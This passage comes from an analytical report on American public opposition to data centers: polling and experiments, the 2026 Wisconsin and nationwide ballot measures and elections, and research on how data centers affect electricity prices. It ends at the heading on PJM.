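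Some of the larger numbers in circulation count people who say they became more supportive, which doesn't measure how much overall support rose. The Rainey Center, a think tank, read voters a statement that modern data centers recycle their water, sometimes for up to ten years. Afterwards 37% said they were more supportive and 6% said they were less supportive, which the center reported as a net shift of 31 points. The 37% can include opponents who became slightly less opposed and supporters who became keener. Masley first took the result to mean that support had risen by 31 points, then withdrew the claim when a reader pointed out the mistake. The same problem affects the survey in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026), where three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers offset people's costs instead of raising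 them.

### Academic experiments

Researchers have run few experiments on this subject. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, notes that research on public opinion of data centers remains limited. It says acceptance depends on perceived costs, benefits and local context.

The most suitable design is a *conjoint experiment*. Researchers describe imaginary data centers that differ in several features, such as the owner, the source of power and the effect on bills, and draw each feature at random. They then estimate the effect of a feature from the average answers:

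effect = average support with the feature − average support without it

Random assignment makes this a fair comparison. For example, data centers described as foreign-owned will on average use as much water and raise bills as much as those described as domestically owned. Respondents also see the features together, as they would in a real proposal, and no single feature stands out as the one the researchers care about.

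Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, used this method in Germany. Who operated the data center mattered most. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Heering (2025) wrote in a thread about the study that effects on local prices and water use also mattered a lot. Voters of different parties had similar preferences except on energy, where supporters of the Greens and the Left strongly preferred renewable power and supporters of the far-right AfD were indifferent.

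In a simpler test, Heering and Voeten prompted some respondents to think about their country's digital independence before asking about data centers in general. This general argument raised support only slightly, whereas the details of a particular project changed it a great deal. The preference for a European operator may not have an American equivalent, since most large developers in the United States are American. The findings on prices and water are more likely to apply there.

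In the United States, researchers at the University of Virginia have run randomized experiments since June 2026. One compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three on their own merits but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry. Another split people into four groups to find out which kinds of community investment they would prefer. The institute's summary includes no effect sizes for either experiment.

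The conclusion about AI fits the AI Policy Institute's result, since guardrails on AI reduced opposition even though they do nothing about noise or water. Masley disagrees, partly because about three-quarters of the opponents in Gallup's survey didn't mention AI. But an experiment doesn't rely on people's own explanations. The evidence suggests that AI plays a substantial role in the opposition, though without effect sizes it's hard to know how it compares with local concerns.

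### Paying residents directly

In June, University of Virginia researchers surveyed about 3,200 adults and asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for all residents would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. The median rose with income, reaching $50,000 in households earning over $150,000.

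If that median includes the people who would refuse any sum, a $10,000 rebate would persuade about 41% of all adults. Another 17% already supported a data center or at least did not need persuading, which would bring the total to 58%.

In October, Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment they would accept for a data center near them, and included the option to say that no amount would be enough. A majority chose that option, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Among those who would take the money, the median amount was again around $10,000, so less than a quarter of all voters would have accepted that much or less.

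The wording probably matters more than any hardening of opinion between June and October. The Virginia question describes a company negotiating with the local government over a rebate for everyone, which sounds like an ordinary public bargain. Heatmap's question offers cash and makes refusal an explicit and respectable choice. The money was hypothetical in both surveys, so some refusals may have expressed disapproval.

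### Would people believe the promise?

A survey question can stipulate a condition. ARI's respondents had to suppose that the data center was paying for its own infrastructure, but residents at a village meeting have to decide whether to believe a company that says it will pay.

Many residents would not believe promises about data centers. In ARI's survey, 80% agreed that large technology companies have too much power over communities when negotiating over data centers, and 77% were concerned about deals made without public input. The essay *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who heard residents say "I don't believe them" about claims of closed-loop cooling, tax payments and a thousand new jobs. Sun's conversations aren't a representative sample, but they suggest a distrust of such claims that the polls leave out.

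In a real dispute, opponents also challenge the promises made for a data center. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, criticized a poll question that offered people lower property taxes in return for a data center, and asked whether the question should mention that other taxes might have to rise. An opponent would raise that point at a public hearing. Residents can't easily check a claim that "the company will pay its share" if the utility has redacted much of the contract, as Alliant at first did in Beaver Dam.

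For these reasons, the increases in the table probably overstate what a developer could gain by announcing the same terms. A binding rule might win more support than a promise, since residents wouldn't need to trust the company. A pollster could test this by randomly splitting a sample into three groups and describing the same payment to one as a voluntary pledge, to another as a clause in a signed contract and to the third as a requirement of state law. The pollster would then ask each group whether they expected the company to pay.

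Offering residents money doesn't necessarily end their opposition either. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a developer offered residents $10,000 each, equal to the median in the Virginia survey, and they compared it to a bribe.

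## Referendums, moratoriums and the November 2026 election

Wisconsin residents were fighting data centers before Marquette first polled on them. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia a week before the October 2025 survey began. Port Washington held a referendum on April 7, 2026, the day before SSRS sent its first invitations for the April survey. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures, and almost all the results went against data centers.

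### Withdrawals without a vote

Microsoft wanted to build on 244 acres near a We Energies power plant in Caledonia, a village next to Mount Pleasant. About 40 people spoke against the plan during more than two hours of public comment at a plan commission meeting, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Laude (2025), in *The Moment That May Have Forced Microsoft out of Caledonia*, suggests that the commission's September 29 meeting was the turning point. Before it began, Prescott Balch, an opposition leader, handed out slips of paper with messages against the project.

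Microsoft withdrew its plan for a data center in Caledonia on October 8, citing "community feedback". The village board had been due to vote on rezoning the land the following Tuesday, according to FOX6 News' *Data center in Caledonia; Microsoft shuts down plans to build*. Microsoft said in its *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview* (2025) that it would work with village and county leaders to look for another site.

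Nobody measured public opinion in Caledonia. People who spend an evening at a plan commission meeting are seldom typical of their village, and 40 speakers could come from a large majority or a determined minority. Microsoft also gave up fairly little by withdrawing, because it had a much larger campus under way next door.

In Carlton, a farming town in northeast Wisconsin, one official's opposition was enough to stop a data center. The developer Cloverleaf dropped its plan in late 2025 after the town chairperson told the company it was not a good fit. "We shook hands and said 'thank you,'" Cloverleaf's chief development officer, Aaron Bilyeu, told Wisconsin Watch (2026).

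### The Port Washington referendum

In 2025 Port Washington, a city of roughly 12,000 people, created a tax incremental district for Vantage's Lighthouse campus. The district will last 20 years and pay for $175 million of infrastructure, according to *Port Washington residents approve referendum requiring TID vetting* (Duran, 2026). Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026) puts the figure for the district at $458 million, which presumably includes other costs.

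A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, responded with a petition for an ordinance on future districts. It collected more than 1,000 signatures, enough to make the council pass the ordinance or put it on the ballot. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that the vote appears to have been the first of its kind in any American municipality.

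The ballot question asked whether to adopt an ordinance that "would bar the City from creating or approving a Tax Incremental District" unless a majority of voters had approved the district first. The ordinance applies only to districts that need "a large capital expenditure" or have a base value or project costs above $10 million. The question did not mention data centers. The City of Port Washington's *Certification of the Board of Canvassers* (2026) records 2,710 votes for the ordinance and 1,371 against, or 66.4% in favor. Support was between 62% and 68% in each of the seven largest wards.

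The ordinance applies only to new districts, so Lighthouse kept its financing and construction continued. The full text is in the City of Port Washington's *Notice of Referendum* (2026), and it defines a tax incremental district but not a "large capital expenditure". The ordinance covers housing and factories as well as data centers, but it doesn't require voter approval for a data center that needs no tax district.

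The 66% is therefore not a local equivalent of Marquette's 69%. Some people who welcomed Lighthouse may have voted yes because they wanted a say over public money, and some opponents may have voted no because they feared losing new housing. Anger about the data center prompted the petition, so many voters surely had it in mind, but the result doesn't show how many. Turnout was nearly 51% of registered voters, so about a third of all registered voters supported the ordinance.

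The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2026 to keep the question off the ballot. Judge Adam Gerol refused to block it in February and dismissed the case in October, although the groups could still appeal (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). Opponents of Lighthouse lost a separate case against its existing subsidy in September (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*). They had more success in December, when a judge ruled that the city had mishandled a neighbor's request for records about the project and awarded the neighbor damages (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*).

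### Wrightstown and Janesville

Two more Wisconsin communities voted later in the year, and *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) reports the results.

| Place and date | What voters decided | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, April 7 | Whether large new tax districts need voter approval | 66% yes | Binding, but only on future districts |
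| Wrightstown, August | Whether the village should provide infrastructure and services for large data centers | 87% no | Advisory |
| Janesville, November 3 | Whether plans worth over $450 million for one site need voter approval | 63% yes | Binding on that site |

Wrightstown voted after residents learned that village leaders had held preliminary talks with a developer. Its referendum was the only one of the three directly about data centers, and it produced by far the largest majority against them.

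The Janesville measure covers a city-owned site where General Motors built cars until 2008. The developer Viridian Partners had proposed an $8 billion campus there with 11 buildings and 800 megawatts of power, but that plan was no longer active by the time people voted. If voters reject a future plan, the next one needs its own referendum, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). Business groups argued that the measure would make it harder to redevelop land that already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. Cathy Erdman, a volunteer who campaigned for the measure, said it would make local government more accountable. Neither argument was about whether data centers do more good than harm.

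### How many projects opponents have stopped

In January 2026, Wisconsin Public Radio listed seven big data center projects in the state. Adding Caledonia and Carlton brings the total to nine. Three went ahead, in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam. Five stalled or failed, in Caledonia, Carlton, DeForest, Menomonie and Janesville. The Kenosha project was still a proposal in January.

By this count, opponents won more often than developers, but the surviving projects include the biggest ones. The Mount Pleasant and Port Washington projects will each use more power than Janesville's 800 megawatts if the companies build them as planned. Counting buildings instead of projects would raise the developers' total, since Mount Pleasant's board approved up to 15 more data centers in one month.

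Any list that starts from news coverage will also exaggerate how often data centers meet resistance, because reporters have little reason to write about a project that nobody opposes. Wisconsin's older, mostly tiny data centers are not among the nine. To find out what share of projects opponents block, a researcher would have to start from every application for a permit or a power connection and track each one to its outcome. Even then, the cause of a failure might be unclear, because a developer who blames local opposition may also have lost a tenant or failed to secure enough power.

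### The November ballot measures

The most complete evidence on voting comes from November 3, 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports the count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones. They rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centers. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of large developments.

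Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures on the same day, 46 of which had results in favor of restriction. Ballotpedia's total is also 46 of 47, but it covers the year through that date, including six earlier votes that all went against data centers. Lundry's list for that day appears to be longer mainly because it includes seven moratoriums in Maine, where Ballotpedia has three.

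This count comes from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker Lundry built. It labels each measure's possible outcomes "restrict" or "allow", so measures where "yes" had opposite meanings can be compared. Restriction won all 13 votes where "yes" would have allowed or supported a data center and 33 of the 34 where "yes" would have restricted one. So a habit of voting yes or no on every measure doesn't explain the results.

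Many of the margins were large. Across all 47 measures, 73% of roughly 260,000 votes were for restriction. Ohio had 21 of the measures. In Wilmington, a small Ohio city, about 80% of voters overturned the council's decision to rezone 546 acres for data centers. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 voters favored restriction. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, also in Illinois, told their council not to approve data centers for AI.

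The margins varied with the type of measure. This table gives Lundry's averages.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Financial guarantee from developers | 1 | 87% |
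| General rule for approving development | 5 | 51% |

Lundry also argues that the words on the ballot mattered. Restriction averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. But those nine include all five of the general rules, which averaged 51%. The average for the other four must have been about:

(9 × 64 − 5 × 51) / 4 ≈ 80%

These four are probably Wilmington's rezonings, which voters rejected by about that margin. Everyone there knew what the land was for, and leaving the words "data center" out of the question doesn't seem to have helped the projects. The 12-point gap therefore seems to come from what the measures would do rather than how they were worded, since voters were much less united on a procedure than on a data center.

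The general rules also produced the closest results. Grove City, Ohio, passed a public-vote requirement for large developments with 55%. Sprigg Township, also in Ohio, adopted zoning, with 53% of 627 votes, because zoning was the only way to gain a say over a data center planned for an old power plant. In Harwood, about 75% of 430 voters rejected an independent review and public hearing for large industrial projects. Some who voted no may have wanted a data center, and others may have disliked the extra regulation.

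### Moratoriums

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, saw the veto as one reason communities turned to ballot measures. The Maine measures on the November ballot included three six-month moratoriums. In Ohio, campaigners proposed a statewide ban on data centers that need 25 megawatts or more, about one-eighth the size of the Beaver Dam project. Many of the local bans that passed in November used the same limit.

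A council can also adopt a moratorium without a public vote, as Madison did. In Wisconsin Rapids, residents filled an auditorium on August 10 to demand one. Martinez reports that they wanted the city to use the time to write what organizer Kaitlyn Federwitz called "the strongest ordinance that Wisconsin has seen".

People can support a moratorium without wanting to end construction permanently. Neither the ballots nor Marquette's question on a one-year ban distinguished these people from those who want a permanent end.

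### What the local results say about opinion

Votes on local measures are a poor sample of national opinion. Residents organize petitions where a developer has arrived and many people are already angry, while towns where residents are content with their data centers have no reason to vote on them. The results therefore probably overstate national opposition.

However, the effect may be small. Lundry reports that in both the NBC News and CBS News exit polls, 76% of voters nationwide opposed a data center in their community. The ballot measures most directly about data centers produced averages only slightly higher, at 78% to 81%. Opposition does not seem to have been much higher in places with a measure on the ballot, at least among people who voted.

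People who did not vote may think differently. In October, the POLITICO Poll found that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home. That was the poll's highest figure yet, but far below 76%. Part of the gap is probably because the poll allows neutral answers, while a referendum, like Marquette's question, does not. People without an opinion can still leave the ballot question blank or stay home.

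It also matters how much voters would give up by rejecting a data center. In Wilmington, the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier, so voters gave up little by rejecting it. In Janesville, the data center was already no longer under consideration. A town that had to choose between a data center and a cut in its school budget might vote differently.

The results also don't show why people voted as they did. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to anger over utility costs and pollution. Lundry thinks the main reason was the cost of living, because people can vote against a data center but not against grocery prices. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Schulz that voters were tired of hearing about projects "way after the fact". All three explanations could be right about different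 voters.

### Crowley, Tiffany and the race for governor

After Milwaukee County Executive David Crowley won the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin in August, the Republican nominee, Congressman Tom Tiffany, accused him of being too supportive of data centers. Crowley's campaign replied that Tiffany had voted for President Trump's 2025 spending bill, which included a tax break for companies that build data centers.

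Neither Tiffany nor Crowley promised to stop construction altogether. *Data Centers, Polling, November Elections, and the Way Forward* (Cortes, 2026), a conservative column, says that Tiffany wanted full local control and approval and that Crowley welcomed data centers that bring their own clean energy. Wisconsin polls that Cortes commissioned from TIPP Insights found that approval of data centers fell from 47% in November 2025 to 19% the following August. Crowley led 43% to 41% in the August poll, and Cortes argued that data centers could decide such a close race.

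*Crowley beats Tiffany to become first Black governor in Wisconsin history* (Ross, 2026) reports that Crowley led Tiffany 54.8% to 45.2% with almost two-thirds of the vote counted, and that Tiffany conceded that night. Tiffany had called Crowley too friendly to data centers, so anyone who treats the result as a verdict on them has to explain why Crowley won. One possible explanation is that voters thought Crowley would do more about the issue, as Marquette's last survey found, but they also preferred him on education and healthcare costs.

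### Candidates in other states

Democrats elsewhere campaigned harder against data centers, and several won major races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long Republican control. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points.

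An August memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Lundry. Trump kept promoting data center construction, which made it harder for Republican candidates to distance themselves from it.

These victories came in an election that went well for Democrats almost everywhere. By Ballotpedia's count two days later, they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, with some races still undecided. A candidate who attacked data centers and won might have won anyway. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions a finding that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The article suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to gain. Campaigns may also have used these advertisements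 mostly in difficult races. Neither the victories nor the advertising figures show how the same candidates would have done if they had ignored the subject.

### How much data centers mattered to voters

Martinez reported on October 20 that only about 5% of people polled in Wisconsin called data centers their top election issue. The figure comes from a Marquette question listing ten issues, on which 5% of respondents chose data centers in July (The Daily Reporter, 2026) and again in August.

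Martinez also quoted a newer result, in which 74% of Wisconsin voters said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. That is lower than August's 78%, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Franklin called it a "real paradox" that voters oppose data centers so strongly but give the issue so little priority. He doubted that data centers would be the pivotal issue.

A simple calculation supports Franklin's doubt. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 5% of voters who put data centers first would otherwise have split evenly, but all voted for Crowley because of the issue. That would have added 2.5 points to Crowley's share and taken 2.5 from Tiffany's, moving the margin by five points. Crowley led by 9.6 points in the partial count, so he would have been ahead even without that gain. The calculation leaves out people for whom data centers were one reason among several,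 who may be a larger group.

Exit polls seem to show that this group was very large. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial one. In the AP Voter Poll, about one voter in four called them "crucial".

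The survey firm TrueDot.ai ran an experiment that helps explain the difference. It interviewed 1,952 registered voters in late October for OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, and divided them at random into two halves. It asked one half directly how strongly the candidates' positions on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% reported any influence.

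The table shows how much a question's wording matters. The 24-point gap is far too large to be chance in samples of nearly a thousand. When a question assumes that an issue had some effect, many people will say it did.

| Survey | What people had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marquette, Wisconsin, July and August | Data centers are the most important of ten issues | 5% |
| NBC poll, October | Data centers are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
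| TrueDot, October | Data centers are the most important of 15 issues | 3% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were "crucial" | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, half of sample | Positions on data centers had an influence, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, other half | Positions on data centers influenced them "a lot" or "some" | 57% |

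None of these questions measures how many people changed their vote. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living. But most of those people would presumably have chosen the same candidate anyway. Voters can also have data centers in mind when they choose another issue. Electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey, at 23%, and someone worried about bills might well pick the cost of living from Marquette's list.

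The party figures in the CBS exit poll suggest that few people chose a candidate on this issue alone. Opposition to a local data center was 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but opponents were also more likely to be Democrats, and most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted for Republican candidates.

An exit poll by Hart Research for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That advantage doesn't show that the issue won votes, especially in a year when voters preferred Democrats on so much else. Based on all this evidence, data centers most likely helped Democrats somewhat without deciding the election.

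Estimates of how many people oppose data centers still differed after the exit polls. Three weeks after the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported opposition 19 points lower than in the NBC and CBS exit polls.

### How companies and governments have responded

Developers have mostly responded to opposition in Wisconsin by moving elsewhere or trying to persuade the public. Microsoft began looking for another site near Caledonia, while the companies behind Lighthouse bought advertisements. Business groups went to court over the Port Washington ordinance and campaigned against Janesville's. They mainly object that a referendum makes all large investments uncertain, including those unrelated to AI.

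The federal government under Trump has continued to encourage construction, including through the tax break in the 2025 spending bill. State legislatures have concentrated on large users of electricity. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2026) lists laws from Maryland, Oregon, Minnesota, Utah and Idaho, and notes that states set the threshold for a "large load" at 20 to 100 megawatts. Four of the five laws date from 2025, so lawmakers were already acting before most of the rise in opposition. Since 2025, legislators have also introduced bills that would make operators report their energy and water use.

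Voters have changed some local tax incentives. Port Washington's ordinance limits one kind of public financing, and a measure in Perry, Ohio, requires hyperscale data center developers to provide a financial guarantee before receiving certain tax breaks. The Perry measure passed with 87% of the vote, more than the average for bans. This is consistent with the strong support for such conditions in opinion polls.

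More votes were due in December, including two referendums in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data center projects and an initiative in Mandan, North Dakota, to prohibit data centers. In Wisconsin, Democrats won the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, so Crowley will not need Republican votes to turn the clean energy condition into law.

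## What is known about effects on bills, water, taxes and jobs

Most Americans expect data centers to raise electricity prices. Most researchers who have studied this found only small changes in household prices through 2024, some upward and some downward. The evidence of a large effect comes mainly from the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest since the middle of 2025. The effects on water, taxes and jobs depend largely on whether one looks at a single town or the whole country.

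### How a new customer changes the average price

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes regulated electricity rates as "essentially one big division problem". Regulators add up what it costs a utility to provide service for a year and divide by the electricity it expects to sell. Much of the cost is fixed, since a utility has to pay for its lines and power plants however much electricity its customers use.

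Take an invented utility that has $1 billion in yearly costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), for an average price of 10 cents. A data center then adds 5 billion kWh of sales. The new average is:

price = ($1 billion + added costs) / 15 billion kWh

| Added costs | Total costs | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.3 billion | 8.7 cents |
| $500 million | $1.5 billion | 10 cents |
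| $700 million | $1.7 billion | 11.3 cents |

The break-even point is $500 million because each added kWh then costs 10 cents to supply, the same as existing kWh. If the added costs are lower, the data center helps pay for the utility's existing lines and plants. If they are higher, other customers help pay for the lines and plants that serve the data center. A household using 800 kWh a month would save about $10.70 a month if the data center added $300 million in costs, and would pay about $10.70 more if it added $700 million.

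A utility with spare capacity in its plants and power lines may need to buy little more than fuel to serve a data center, but one that has to build must pay today's prices for equipment. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) point to a backlog of orders for gas turbines, a shortage of transformers and high tariffs on Chinese solar panels.

Even when the average cost of electricity falls, bills don't fall until regulators recalculate rates by dividing the utility's costs by its sales. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining new, higher costs with old, lower sales figures. In the example, dividing $1.3 billion by the old 10 billion kWh would give a price of 13 cents per kWh, when the correct price is 8.7 cents.

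The example also leaves out the wholesale market, where many utilities buy power. Grid operators use the cheapest plants first, and the last plant they need sets the price that all of them are paid. A data center can therefore raise costs for customers of other utilities without helping to cover those utilities' fixed costs.

### Large-load tariffs

The averages above assume that everyone pays the same price per kWh. In practice, regulators set different prices for homes, shops and factories, and a large-load tariff adds another set for very large users. Suppose the data center adds $700 million in costs. The outcome for everyone else depends on the price it pays:

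| Data center's price per kWh | Data center pays | Everyone else's price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cents (its full added cost) | $700 million | 10 cents |
| 11.3 cents (the new average) | $567 million | 11.3 cents |
| 10 cents (the old average) | $500 million | 12 cents |

Regulators also have to plan for a data center that uses less power than it asked for. If the utility builds everything and the data center takes only half the electricity at 14 cents per kWh, the data center pays $350 million. Other customers have to cover the remaining $350 million, or 3.5 cents per kWh, less whatever the utility saves on fuel. According to WRI, an environmental research organization, the utility AEP Ohio makes data centers pay for at least 85% of the energy they subscribe to, even if they use less. Under that rule, the data center would pay at least $595 million, and the cost to other customers would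 fall to about one cent per kWh.

The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin approved a revised version of We Energies' data center tariff on April 24, 2026, eight days after SSRS finished interviewing for the national survey. The commission's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) calls the revision an improvement for existing customers. Large data centers must now pay the entire cost of new power plants and solar farms that We Energies needs to serve them, according to VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators*.

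The commissioners also required data centers to commit to at least 15 years and lowered the size at which the tariff applies from 500 megawatts to 100, Insight on Business' *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK’d* reports. The first phase of Microsoft's Mount Pleasant campus needs about 450 megawatts, so on its own it would have fallen below the original threshold.

We Energies said the plan ensures that other customers will not subsidize data centers. One commissioner said those customers should not pay "a single cent", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *State Regulators Change We Energies’ Data Center Rates to Protect Customers* (2026). Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group, also welcomed the decision but called it preliminary.

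These statements describe what the tariff should do, and it is too early to check them against bills. Utilities usually recover the cost of a power plant over several decades, so if a data center leaves after 15 years, someone else may have to pay the rest. Assigning the cost of a new plant to one customer is also easier than dividing the cost of power lines that everyone uses. The tariff doesn't apply to Meta's data center in Beaver Dam, which has a separate contract with Alliant.

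In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, the best-known critique of such arrangements, Harvard researchers Martin and Peskoe (2025) argue that utilities compete for technology companies by offering them discounts, then recover the money through other customers' rates. They examined nearly 50 regulatory cases, but many of the contracts were confidential. Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers* describes a Louisiana case in which the utility Entergy asked to build 2,250 megawatts of gas plants for Meta. Meta took no part in the case, although the need for the plants depended on its plans.

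### Where companies build

Comparing electricity prices in places with and without data centers can mislead, because companies choose their sites partly for cheap power. Suppose prices in a state were about to fall by one cent per kWh, and a data center raised them by half a cent. Prices would still fall by half a cent, and in a simple comparison the data center would appear to have caused the drop.

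Price comparisons can also overstate how much data centers raise electricity bills. Developers want a quick connection to the grid, and a utility that can provide one may charge more because it has spent heavily on its network. Data centers also cluster near large cities, where electricity often costs more anyway.

This problem affects the industry's most widely cited evidence. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states with large increases in demand between 2019 and 2024 had lower electricity prices overall. Demand in North Dakota grew by almost 40%, partly because of data centers, and the price fell about three cents per kWh after inflation, according to a newspaper report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025). The researchers attributed most of the rate increases elsewhere to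 poles, wires and disaster protection.

The state comparison is good evidence that rising demand doesn't necessarily raise prices, but it doesn't show what would have happened in North Dakota without the data centers. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, says the laboratory's more recent work had similar results except in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

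### Studies of household prices

Watten and colleagues tried to solve the siting problem with an *instrumental variable*, something that affects where data centers go but has no other link to electricity prices. They used the length of the interstate highways that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow these highways, and data centers need fiber. The method has two steps:

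1. Predict each state's data center capacity from the length of its planned highways, its population, its economic output and other traits.
2. Compare household electricity prices with the predicted capacity, not the actual capacity.

The prediction leaves out each company's reasons for preferring one state's electricity prices to another's. Using data for 48 states from 2015 to 2024, Watten and colleagues concluded that data centers had lowered household prices. They give the effect as a 3.5% drop for each doubling of capacity. But their model uses logarithms, and its coefficient of −0.035 actually implies a smaller drop:

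2^(−0.035) ≈ 0.976, or about 2.4% lower

The 95% range runs from about 1% to 8% lower.

The result depends on the highways having no other connection to prices after accounting for population and output. This is hard to verify because a state with long highways may also have cheaper land for wind farms or longer power lines to maintain. Planned highway length is fixed, so the researchers could not use it to compare each state with its own past. When they made that comparison without it, the effect was close to zero. A separate test of year-to-year changes also found no effect. The study is better evidence against a large national price increase through 2024 than for a decrease.

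NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, cites the study in support of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House promise from March 2026 that data centers would not raise household bills. Seven large technology companies signed it. But the study covers prices only up to 2024, so it can't show whether the companies will keep the pledge, and Watten and colleagues warn that equipment shortages could reverse their result. Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which profit from higher demand.

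Other researchers found small increases. Rana, Kaps and Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, linked 385 data centers to the prices of the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by 0.17 cents per kWh, about 4% of the total increase over the period. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that industrial customers paid 0.54 cents more, or 15% of their increase.

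The increase in the Harvard and Pennsylvania study came from colocation centers, which rent space to other companies. The researchers found no clear increase from the largest technology companies' own centers, possibly because those companies negotiate contracts that cover more of their costs, but the estimate doesn't establish this. Netessine held a part-time role at Amazon until April 2026, though the team received no research money from the companies it studied.

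MIT researchers estimated the effect of data centers on household electricity prices at 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, according to Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). A Georgia Tech working paper compared electricity prices in counties before and after their first data center. In counties that share a utility with few others, where a local effect should be easiest to see, household prices rose by 3.6% and industrial prices by 6.6%.

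*Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026) reports that Rutgers University researchers compared household spending on electricity in 22,834 ZIP codes across 24 states from 2014 to 2024. A nearby data center added about $2.09 to a typical monthly bill, but the effect disappeared when the researchers compared whole utility territories. One reason is that utilities spread costs over all their customers, so a household next to a data center pays the same rate as one 50 miles away with the same utility. Comparing households near a data center with those farther away can therefore miss an increase that everybody pays.

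The studies also cover different lengths of time. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models the cheapest way to run existing power plants in every hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centers. It estimates that data centers raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average. The model uses the same plants in both cases, so it leaves out any new plants that utilities build in response. It also leaves out the sharing of fixed costs. Wholesale prices can therefore rise while the average household price barely changes.

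Data centers' share of electricity use also varies widely by state. They used about 4.5% of the country's electricity in 2024, but more than 20% of Virginia's. Aldern (2026), in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, reports that in four or more states, the largest data centers alone use at least 10% of the electricity sold. Even so, household electricity prices in Virginia rose by about the national average from 2019 to 2024.

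### PJM since 2025

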